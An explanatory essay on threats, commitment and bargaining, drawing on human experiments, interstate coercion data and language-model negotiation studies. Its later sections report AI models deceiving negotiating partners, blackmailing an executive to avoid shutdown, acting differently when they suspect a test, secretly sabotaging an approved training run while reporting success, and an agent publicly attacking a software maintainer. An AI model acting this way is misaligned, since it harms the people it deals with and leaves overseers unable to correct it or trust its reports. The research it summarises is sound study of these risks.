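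Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty that high, even though proposers offered more to those who did. Women and people who disliked inequality were especially likely to choose a weak penalty. Chen and colleagues tested whether responders chose weak penalties to leave room for a deal in case the proposer was stubborn too. They told some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept, and the results suggested that this was not the motive. In Jena, by contrast, responders reacted slightly to the risk of a clash, demanding about €0.34 less when proposers could commit as well.

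Inexperience may explain part of this reluctance. In *Never Retreat, Never Surrender*, Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar (2010) had 144 students in Granada, Spain, play a version of Chicken with a mild penalty for crashing.

| | B holds firm | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds firm** | €2, €2 | €8, €4 |
| **A yields** | €4, €8 | €5, €5 |

Player A chose a rule for responding to each of B's possible moves. If B can't see the rule, A should do whatever pays best in each case, which means yielding if B holds firm. B can work this out, so B holds firm and gets €8. In one version, A could show B the rule and could not change it afterwards. A should then commit to holding firm whatever B does. If B held firm too, A would get €2 instead of the €4 from yielding, but B does best to yield, so A gets €8.

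In the first round, students did not see the advantage of committing. Over ten more rounds against new partners, they gradually learned to use the threat and shifted the payoffs in their favor. Responders in Jena committed from the first round to demanding more than responders in the ultimatum game would insist on. Naming a minimum price is familiar from everyday bargaining, whereas threatening to hurt oneself if the other side holds firm takes more thought.

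Sending a delegate is one of Schelling's ways to commit. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested it in an ultimatum game. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, because a proposer in an ultimatum game already makes a final offer. Responders may have been less willing to reject an offer when doing so would also hurt a delegate who was only doing a job.

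Chlaß and Miettinen, who discuss the experiment, note that delegates helped the side that sent them if the other side could observe the delegates' incentives. When the proposer could not observe the responder's delegation, it gave the responder no credibility, and Fershtman and Gneezy found that it lowered the responder's share because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer.

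### Threats and promises in words alone

Most threats in everyday life come without a commitment device. In a third version of the Granada game, A could send B a message about the chosen rule, but the message didn't have to be true. Many players lied to get the better outcome, and their opponents punished them for it.

Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Promises, Threats and Fairness* compared threats directly with promises. The subjects were business and economics students in Stockholm, who played once, anonymously. A seller could invest 60 kronor (about $8 at the time) to create 100 kronor. If she did, the buyer proposed how to divide the 100, and she could accept or reject. If she rejected his proposal, he got nothing and she lost her 60. If she accepted an offer of 80, each made a profit of 20.

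A seller who expects the buyer to care only about money should never invest, because once she has spent the 60 she would accept almost any offer. In one version, the students could not communicate. In another, the seller could write to the buyer when she invested, and in a third, the buyer could write to the seller before she decided whether to invest.

| | No messages | Seller writes | Buyer writes |
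|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the seller | 48.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Seller's average profit | −12.9 | −6.4 | 8.8 |

Nine of the 21 sellers who invested and wrote a message threatened to reject anything below a stated amount. Four buyers respected the threat and five offered less. Only one of the five sellers who were offered less carried out her threat, by rejecting an equal split of the 100. Another threatened to reject anything under 80 but accepted 30. Promises were much more reliable. Ten of the 16 investments in the buyers' version followed an explicit promise of 70 or 80, and all ten buyers kept their word.

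Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the gap by assuming that people dislike both inequality and going back on their word. These motives support each other in a buyer who has promised a fair split, but they can conflict in a seller who has threatened to reject an unfair one. If she accepts an offer of 50, she loses 10 and the buyer gains 50. If she rejects it, she loses 60 and he gets nothing. He ends up 60 ahead either way, so rejecting the offer costs her 50 without making the outcome more equal.

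In their model, the largest offer that a seller can credibly threaten to reject is

(L + 100a) / (1 + 2a),

up to the fair offer of 80. Here L is what going back on her word would cost her, in kronor, and a measures how much she minds being behind. If L is 70 and she doesn't mind at all, she can credibly reject anything below 70, which would secure her a profit. If a is 1, the limit falls to about 57, which doesn't cover her investment. The more she cares about inequality, the closer the limit comes to 50. Fairness therefore helps a seller who would otherwise have accepted very little, but it undermines the larger threats that she needs in order to recover her 60.

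Nine threats and ten promises are a small sample. Buyers made 17 explicit promises of 70 or 80, but sellers did not invest after seven of them, so nobody knows whether those buyers would have kept their word. Ellingsen and Johannesson doubt that sellers could tell honest promises from false ones, since the messages that attracted investment looked much like those that did not. They also point out that the threatener in their experiment was the weaker party, who had already paid 60. The pattern might reverse if a kidnapper made the threats and a hostage made the promises.

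### Imitating stubborn people

In reputational bargaining, ordinary people gain by imitating a few who will never back down. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, report a laboratory test in which each side first named a demand. If the demands conflicted, the two sides held out until one gave in. Some of the players were stubborn by design, and students imitated them. A few students instead asked for so little at the start that they avoided a standoff even with a stubborn opponent.

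In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) added the option to leave. In their experiment, 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen took turns proposing how to split a sum that shrank by a tenth each round. In some groups, a student had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70%. The students knew this, but not whether their current opponent was a robot. In some groups, either side could also end the bargaining, which gave each of them a third of what was left.

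The outside option principle implies that an option worth a third should not affect the split between ordinary bargainers, because each can expect nearly half by staying. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton found support for this principle in an earlier laboratory test. According to Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar, a threat to leave affected the split only if the split made leaving credible.

The option to leave with a third of the total matters when some opponents are stubborn. A robot that insists on 70% leaves students only 30%, so they do better to leave, which makes imitating the robot pointless. In groups with robots, Heggedal and colleagues found that 45% of students' opening demands were for exactly 70% when nobody could leave, compared with 13% when both sides could. The average delay fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3.

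In groups without robots, about a tenth of students opened by asking for more than two thirds, whether or not anyone could leave. Heggedal and colleagues take this as a rough estimate of how many people are stubborn by nature. The result also suggests that imitation requires a shared idea of what a stubborn person would demand. Without the robots to supply one, a student who asked for 70% couldn't assume that others would see the demand as a sign of stubbornness. Shame at being caught seems to have had little effect, since the rate of imitation hardly changed when students knew that their opponents would later learn whether they had faced a robot or a person.

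Having the option to leave saved students time but didn't save them money. In groups with robots, students who could leave still lost about 11% of the total on average when they bargained with each other. They lost only 2% in the games that ended in agreement. The rest of the loss came from people leaving, some of whom had been offered more than a third. If the proposer asks for 60% and the responder leaves, she loses about 7% of the total, he loses about 27%, and they end up with equal shares. Some people evidently thought this was worth doing. The option to leave should have made threats to hold out useless, but it also let people punish greed at a small loss to themselves.

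Concern for fairness can also weaken the proposer's position when he is free to make another offer. In an ordinary ultimatum game, the rules commit him to a single offer. Fanning and Kloosterman (2022), in *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, removed that commitment by letting the proposer make new offers until the responder accepted. If the responder might be someone who insists on equal payoffs, she has a reason to wait for a better offer, and the proposer has a reason to make it at once. Theory predicts almost immediate agreement on equal payoffs if both are patient, and the student participants behaved much as predicted.

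In *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2017), students divided chips that were in some cases worth three times as much to the proposer as to the other player. The proposer then had to give away three quarters of the chips to equalize payoffs, so simply splitting the chips in half would not have done so. The proposer's power in an ultimatum game therefore seems to come largely from being unable to make another offer.

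### Threats between states

Governments threaten each other over much larger stakes than people do in experiments, and no experimenter makes them carry out their threats. The political scientist Todd Sechser, whose theory of coercion appeared earlier, collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state made a compellent threat against another. A compellent threat demands that the target change something, such as by withdrawing troops or giving up territory, whereas a deterrent threat demands only that the target not do something. He included a case only if a state made an explicit demand and backed it with a threat of military force.

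Targets met the demands in full in about 41% of these cases. The success rate is about 30% if we leave out cases in which the threatener had to fight seriously before the target complied. This is surprisingly low, since the threateners were usually much stronger than their targets. Nuclear weapons don't seem to have helped either. In a 2013 study, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states.

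*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argues that a threat can fail because the state making it is strong. A target that gives in shows that it can be coerced, and a strong state is well placed to make more demands. The target therefore compares what it would lose by fighting with what it would lose by giving in to this demand and any that might follow.

The prospect of further demands can raise Ellsberg's critical risk enough to make a threat fail. In the earlier example, where the target got 100, 60 or 0, the critical risk was 0.4. Suppose complying brings an even chance of a second demand that costs another 40. Complying is then worth 40 on average instead of 60, and the critical risk rises to 0.6. A strong state that would punish resistance with probability 0.55 now fails to get its way, while a weaker state that would do so with probability 0.45 succeeds if the target is sure it could never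 make a second demand.

The strong state could make up for this by asking for 20 less or paying the target 20. But it has to know how much the target fears the next demand, and the target has a reason to exaggerate. If the strong state guesses too low, it offers too little and the target resists.

The Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 fit this argument well. The Soviet Union wanted Finland to move the border back from Leningrad, hand over some islands and lease it a naval base. It offered a larger area of Soviet land in return. Finland refused, partly because its leaders feared that more demands would follow. The Soviet Union invaded, and Finland lost more territory than it had originally been asked to give up. Yet the fear was reasonable. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

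Other explanations also fit the low success rate. A strong state gives up little by making a threat, so a target may doubt that the state cares enough to carry it out. A strong state may also demand more than a weak one would, which raises the risk of refusal, as in Sechser's earlier theory. These explanations differ in what the target believed when it refused. The dataset does not record those beliefs, and governments often have reasons to hide them.

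### Threats that never enter the record

States decide when to threaten partly by how they expect the target to respond, so the threats on record are not a random sample of disputes. A list of threats omits cases in which nobody needed to make one and cases in which a state considered a threat but decided it would fail. The political scientist James Fearon drew attention to this selection effect in the 1990s.

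Suppose a strong state wants something from 100 weaker ones. Fifty comply before it makes any threat, because they can see its army. It judges that another 20 will never give in, and leaves them alone. It threatens the remaining 30, and ten comply. Its recorded success rate is one in three, although it got what it wanted from 60 of the 100 states. If it had also threatened the 20 it left alone, and they had all refused, the rate would have been one in five with no change in its power.

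Now suppose a weaker state gets no concessions unless it makes threats. It makes only ten, all over matters where it has a local advantage, and five succeed. Its threats appear more effective than the strong state's. The gap between nuclear and other states could arise in the same way, so it doesn't show that nuclear weapons are useless for coercion. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the size of each army. They can't easily adjust for what a target already knew about the threatener's strength and resolve, which determines whether a dispute gets as far as an open threat.

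Selection also affects the targets. A target that holds out after seeing the other side's army probably has some reason to, such as an ally or a cause it values highly, so the targets of open threats tend to be unusually determined. This would make threats by strong states fail often even if no target worried about further demands.

Deterrent threats are even harder to count. If a state threatens to retaliate against an attack and no attack comes, the threat may have worked, or the other state may never have planned to attack. Compellent threats are easier to judge because compliance is a visible change. But researchers may find no evidence of threats that governments make privately or only hint at.

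Experiments avoid much of this problem. In Jena, Chlaß and Miettinen decided at random who could commit, and recorded every minimum, including the secret ones. They could therefore compare responders who could commit with similar responders who couldn't. In Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment, the students chose what to write, so threats and promises were not assigned at random. The nine threats came from sellers who had already decided to invest, and who may have done so because they expected the threat to work. The study therefore measures the effect of being able to send a message more reliably than it measures the effect of a threat.

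### Small sums and large ones

The students in Jena typically went home with €11, so turning down an insulting offer might lose them only a few euros. A person who stood to lose a year's salary might accept the offer, or might bargain harder because there was more to win. None of these experiments varied the stakes enough to tell. The students were also young and often studied economics or business, and Ellingsen and Johannesson suspected that their own subjects were more selfish than average. Leaders who threaten other states have advisers, usually answer to other people, and may have spent their careers learning to judge an opponent's resolve.

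Most of these experiments also limited the harm that one side could do. It could refuse a deal, which left the other with little or nothing from the session, but it could not destroy what the other already owned, as an army or an extortionist can. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about hard bargaining, and only indirectly about extortion.

Binding commitments usually led to agreement in Jena, while most threats between states failed. What made each threat believable helps explain the difference. In Jena, a computer enforced the commitment and showed it to the other side. States have nothing so reliable and are closer to the Stockholm sellers, who had only their word. Four of nine buyers respected those sellers' threats, which is close to the rate at which states complied, but nine cases are too few to draw conclusions from the similarity.

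The experiments also removed the danger at the center of Sechser's argument, that giving in will invite another demand from the same threatener. Students in Jena and Granada never met the same partner twice, and those in Stockholm played only once. This could be one reason they conceded to binding commitments more readily than states concede to threats. An experiment in which the same threatener could make further demands would test the argument directly.

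But many students refused unequal offers even though they had no reputation to protect. In Oslo and Copenhagen, some gave up money just to deny a greedy opponent the larger share. If people do this over a few euros with a stranger, anger may also explain some refusals between states that look like careful concern for the future. Finland's leaders had reason to fear the next demand, but they may also have resented the first one, and we can't separate the two motives using the record of threats and outcomes.

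## Experiments with language models: knowing the counterpart and making threats

Historical records of threats between states seldom show what either side believed. In experiments with language models, researchers can tell each side exactly what the other wants, change one fact at a time, and read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. That reasoning is useful evidence, although it may leave out what determined the decision.

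### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing a counterpart's preferences gives a negotiator leverage. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model bargained over the sale of a car and had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value and color. Each side's preferences were private and random, so a buyer might care a lot about getting a sedan and very little about the warranty.

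Some agents also received a ranked list of what mattered to the other side. They were told to treat its top priorities as leverage, concede nothing without getting something in return, and offer just enough for it to accept. The table shows average scores from 100 negotiations in each condition, where 0 is a side's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Ended without a deal |
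|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. The safest conclusion is that the information didn't help the seller.

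These averages appear to leave out negotiations that failed. If we count a failure as zero for both sides, informing the seller leaves the Qwen buyer's score at about 0.56 and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. With DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller hardly changed the failure rate, so the buyer's gain remains.

The agents did understand the lists. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were right about more than 70% of the priorities they attributed to the seller. Before any offer was made, one buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, and cared little about the trade-in or the down payment.

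To find out why this knowledge didn't help, Cosentino and colleagues measured each change in an agent's offer in two ways. The first is how far the offer moved toward what the agent believed the other side wanted:

concession = sum of max(0, d × Δ).

Here Δ is the change in the offer on one term, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The sign d is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of that term and −1 if the agent believes it wants less. The sum covers every term the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. The second measure, own gain, is the average movement in the agent's favor on its own top priorities.

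Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in value. It cuts the price by 0.2, as the buyer wants, and lowers the trade-in value by 0.3 in return. Its concession is 0.2 and its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.3)/2, or 0.05. If it cuts the price and asks for nothing in return, its own gain is −0.1.

A good negotiator gives up things it cares little about in exchange for things it values, so its own gain should be positive when it concedes. In the experiment, own gain was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers generally moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted, so they mainly learned what to give away from a list of the buyer's wishes. Qwen buyers held back what they thought the seller wanted, but DeepSeek buyers were more accommodating.

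The final deals show the same pattern. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. The price differed by less than $1,000 on average from deals in which the buyer had conceded.

The first price that either side named was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the two sides cared about price. These agents tended to stay near the opening price, although it wasn't a commitment, since they could abandon it without penalty.

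Cosentino and colleagues then tried to teach the agents to trade concessions. Before each offer, an agent had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. Among informed Qwen agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the proposals made sense individually but together moved the talks backward. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

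The design made it hard to apply pressure. Each side's walk-away point was the worst contract it was allowed to sign, so almost any deal was better than none, and a threat to leave would not have been credible. The instructions also stressed the importance of reaching a deal, but both sides had these instructions, so they don't explain why the informed side failed to benefit.

The experiment shows that knowing a counterpart's interests is not enough to give a negotiator leverage. An informed seller knew which terms the buyer valued, but it still had to predict what the buyer would do if the seller refused to concede. The experiment didn't test threats, because neither side could harm the other except by refusing a deal.

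### Why the uninformed side did better

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found a similar pattern in bargaining over a single price. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each bargained with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round, both sides named a price and wrote a message at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing.

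The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum. An informed agent knew the other side's exact limit, while an uninformed one knew only the range it came from. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $1.50 for a bag of rice and knows that the buyer would pay up to $2.50. If the buyer doesn't know the seller's limit, theory suggests the seller should get most of the $1 gain from trading. The table shows how much of the gain the informed side got, averaged over 80 negotiations in each case.

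| Model | Seller's share when only the seller was informed | Buyer's share when only the buyer was informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

When both sides knew both limits, they split the gain roughly equally. Knowing more than the other side was therefore a disadvantage for every model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side made demanding offers and the informed side moved toward them. A buyer who doesn't know how low the seller can go has a reason to start near the bottom of the range. An informed seller knows the buyer can pay more and could ignore such an offer, but these sellers made concessions. In de Weerd and colleagues' simulations, agents that understood a stubborn partner also got the smaller share.

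Informed agents often misled the other side but didn't profit from it. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five models, rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness, even against their own interest). The average ratings were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. GPT-5.2 judged the uninformed agents slightly too trusting, but they got the better deals.

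Training can make a model bargain much harder. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the gain. Training it as a buyer moved prices in its favor by 45% of the available gain, and training it as a seller moved them by 35% to 47%. In both roles, the model also became less honest. One trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by agreeing.

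These trained models faced an untrained opponent that never adapted. A model trained to play both roles against itself reached fewer deals and wasted up to 14% more of the available gain. Its messages stayed bland while its price demands became extreme. Poor bargaining by off-the-shelf models is therefore weak evidence about what a company could get from a model trained to maximize profit.

### Claims that nothing backs up

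A negotiator can attempt a commitment simply by telling the other side that its position is final. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured how often models make this claim without justification. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Some agents had only written instructions, while others could consult a simulated user, who also had to approve the final deal.

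Agents with a user presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of negotiations, compared with 2.92% for agents without one. In one case, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

This tactic had a correlation of only 0.08 with an agent's payout, compared with 0.39 for how demanding the agent's opening offer was. One would expect this if the claims weren't credible, since nothing stopped the agents from going back on them. The figures don't prove that the tactic is useless, because agents may resort to it when a negotiation is already going badly.

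Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but this advantage disappeared when the user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you". Having to get someone's approval, as Schelling's delegates do, therefore didn't by itself strengthen their position. A few agents also invented an outside option by threatening to turn to other buyers when there were none.

An announcement's effects are even harder to predict if the two sides disagree about what announcements mean. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models wrote a private plan, announced a move publicly and then acted, over ten rounds of six games. When a model broke its word, it had usually planned to do so before making the announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, this was true of more than 90% of broken announcements.

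The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break almost all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for making or breaking them. When models with different interpretations played together, their payoffs were unequal from the first round and stayed unequal through all ten. A model's record of keeping its word in one setting is therefore poor evidence that it will carry out a threat in another.

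Enforceable contracts avoid some of these problems, but only if the other side can't easily undo them. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies bargaining in which one side has already made an investment it can't recover, like the sellers in Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment. Option contracts that the two agents could renegotiate didn't protect the investment.

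### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave models far more ways to threaten each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six times, and each model played once against itself.

In every turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an actual move. The signal and the move didn't have to match. The possible moves ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. For his analysis, Payne gave each aggressive move a number up to 1,000. Nuclear alerts and similar displays started at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons was 450, and threats of strategic nuclear attack were 850. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the moves.

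Nuclear pressure rarely made an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level moves for which he could observe the opponent's response. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them, and after 18% of those that involved actual use of tactical weapons. De-escalation meant only that the opponent chose a less aggressive move. No model in any game chose any of the eight options that were concessions.

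The 25% figure is close to the success rate of threats between real states, but it measures something different. Many of the 268 moves were attacks rather than threats, and reducing violence is a much weaker response than meeting a demand. To judge whether nuclear moves had any effect, we would also need to know how opponents responded to conventional ones.

The rules of the simulation made backing down unattractive. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A lead of five points won the game. A side that responded to nuclear pressure with restraint therefore usually lost territory. In Ellsberg's terms, the rules made compliance worse for the threatened side and so raised the critical risk a threat had to exceed. Human leaders also fear losing territory, but they usually have more at stake in a nuclear war than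 the outcome of a game.

The timing of signals also made threats less useful. Both leaders moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. A signal could therefore help build a reputation, but it couldn't deter the opponent's move in the same turn.

### Reputations, deadlines and credibility

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and acted accordingly. Opponents rated its resolve as highly credible 51% of the time, more often than any other model's, but they believed it would hold back. It lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, even though, according to Payne, it had the stronger nuclear forces.

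GPT-5.2 also sometimes signaled a nuclear move and then did less. In one game, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had bluffed about nuclear moves twice, and called it a systematic bluffer. Opponents could learn that escalation was safe, because GPT-5.2 followed through on its mild signals but sometimes not on its harsh ones. Their decisions depended on how they expected it to respond, and its larger arsenal didn't change that expectation.

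Claude managed its reputation differently. Its low-level moves matched its signals 84% of the time. At the middle level, which included limited nuclear displays, its moves were more aggressive than its signals 70% of the time. Opponents saw this pattern in the record of past turns but didn't adjust to it, and Claude won all six of its games that had no deadline.

Deadlines reversed these results. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline, while Claude won only two of six. GPT-5.2 also became much more aggressive. The median of its most aggressive move in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

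One of these games was a standoff with a 12-turn limit. By turn 11, Claude led by 3.98 points and needed only about one more to win. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 chose a strategic nuclear threat and won. It won because of the rule that awarded territory to the more aggressive side. The threat didn't persuade Claude to give in, since no model surrendered in any game.

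The change in GPT-5.2's win rate is based on 12 games. If its six wins had fallen at random among those games, the chance of it losing all four games without a deadline would have been about 3%. This suggests a real difference, but deadlines may not have caused it. Payne built deadlines into particular crises, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, so the games with deadlines also had different stakes from those without. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would help separate the effect of the deadline from that of the stakes.

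Payne also argues that escalation can speed up when two sides believe each other's threats, because both may press ahead. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself.

| Players | Credibility on both sides | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

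The two copies of Claude escalated quickly, but the two copies of Gemini, which had low credibility, made a nuclear move first. The two copies of GPT-5.2 had high credibility and never went beyond nuclear signaling. These games show that credibility doesn't guarantee restraint, but not that it makes escalation faster.

The leaders' assigned personalities also complicate the comparison. Payne's instructions described one leader as cautious and concerned about appearing weak, and the other as unpredictable and willing to take risks. When Gemini wrote that its "intuitive" style and bravado were tools for keeping opponents off balance, it was using words from its assigned profile. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style. The profiles are therefore less likely to explain the differences between models, but they may still have made all three models more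 aggressive and more concerned with reputation.

Random accidents also caused escalation. A nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more aggressive, and only the side that made the move knew this was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme move that an accident made more aggressive. An opponent that saw only the final move could easily mistake the accident for a deliberate attack or evidence of resolve.

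Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings and that newer models may behave differently. The simulation is better evidence that models can exploit an opponent's expectations than of how often their threats would succeed.

### Warning a model about an audit

Other experiments have tested whether a warning can stop a model from making threats of its own. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported that models from several developers would resort to blackmail in a simulated company. In the scenario, a model working with the company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

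*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) adds a stated chance of an audit to the model's instructions and tests Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1 with probabilities of 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 95%. Harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. The models also discussed the probability more often in their reasoning. If a company would punish blackmail anyway, announcing the audit is a warning in Schelling's sense, so the company doesn't need a commitment device to make it believable.

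Ellsberg's critical risk predicts a sharper response from an agent with fixed payoffs. Suppose a model values staying in operation at 100 and being shut down at 0, and expects blackmail to save it unless an audit catches it. If getting caught would be worth −300, the critical risk is

(100 − 0) / (100 − (−300)) = 0.25.

The model should then blackmail the executive at stated probabilities of 0%, 5% and 10%, and refrain at 50% and 95%. If getting caught only meant being shut down, which would happen anyway, the critical risk would be 1, so only certain detection would deter the model. A model that responds to a lower probability must therefore care about something besides survival, or respond to the warning for a different reason.

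A falling average is consistent with a threshold in each run. If half the runs had a critical risk of 25% and the other half could not be deterred, raising the audit probability from 10% to 50% would cut the blackmail rate in half. If models, or runs of one model, had many different thresholds, the average would fall more gradually. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing much more closely spaced audit probabilities, with many runs at each one.

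Other results fit less easily with a simple weighing of consequences. The researchers told some models that blackmail would lead to engineers being laid off or other AI agents being deactivated. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but their behavior didn't change consistently. Either they gave little weight to harm to others, or they weren't weighing consequences the way the threshold rule assumes.

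The researchers also told some models outright that the scenario was a behavioral evaluation. This reduced Sonnet 4's harmful behavior as much as a high audit probability did, but it had a smaller effect on R1 and almost none on Opus 4. Sonnet 4 may therefore have responded to the audit warning partly because it took the warning as a sign of a test.

### Newer models and hidden misconduct

*From 8B to Frontier*, posted in May 2026, extends the blackmail test to 22 models. It compares a notice that a compliance team would review the model's actions with a notice that no human would see them, using 100 runs per condition. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive 24 percentage points less often when it was told of a review. DeepSeek V3.2's rate hardly differed, at 94% with the review notice and 98% with the other.

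A review notice can also act as an implied instruction to behave well. GPT-4.1's rate was 71% with the notice and 9% when its instructions explicitly told it not to endanger people's safety. Direct instructions had a much larger effect than the prospect of a review. This comparison doesn't test a threshold rule, because neither notice gave a probability.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed the executive in at most 1% of runs under every set of instructions, so a warning could hardly lower the rate further. The improvement may be genuine, but Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test, so it might behave differently if it believed the situation was real.

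*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it documents other kinds of misconduct in newer models. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI training experiment that its team had approved. It reasoned that the team would notice and restart the run if it canceled it openly, so it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. It disclosed the change only when the project leader asked directly what had run.

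Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario while looking for such failures, so the rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. The result does show a weakness of deterrence by observation. A model that expects people to undo open resistance may look for a way to resist without being noticed. An audit can discourage this only if the model expects the audit to uncover the hidden act.

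Coercion by an AI agent has also occurred outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an autonomous agent's proposed code change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Because the attack came first, he had no chance to prevent it by making clear beforehand that he would refuse.

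Models can also respond badly to threats. In preliminary tests for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), some models seemed never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. A threatener can't sway the first kind of model by threatening worse harm, and doesn't need a serious threat to sway the second.

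## Experiments with language models: redirecting threats to a harmless target

A model with a surrogate goal treats one particular harmless threat like a harmful one. If it does this reliably, it may protect the person it works for, because threateners then have no need to use the harmful threat. In other cases, a model that gives in to a pointless threat is usually making a mistake.

### How a surrogate goal works

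Suppose an AI agent negotiates for a shop owner. A rival shop demands $200 and threatens, if she refuses, to spend $100 on hostile advertising that would cost her $1,000 in sales. To prepare for such threats, the owner has given her agent an added goal, to care as much about a rival burning $100 as about a rival spending $100 on hostile advertising. The rival can now threaten to burn $100 instead.

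The table assumes that the agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time and that the rival always carries out its threat after a refusal.

| | Threat to advertise | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's loss if the agent gives in | $200 | $200 |
| Owner's loss if the agent refuses | $1,000 | $0 |
| Rival's loss if the agent refuses | $100 | $100 |
| Owner's average loss | $520 | $120 |
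| Rival's average gain | $80 | $80 |

The rival does equally well whether it threatens the original target or the harmless one, so it keeps its leverage. The owner pays as often as before, but a failed threat no longer hurts her.

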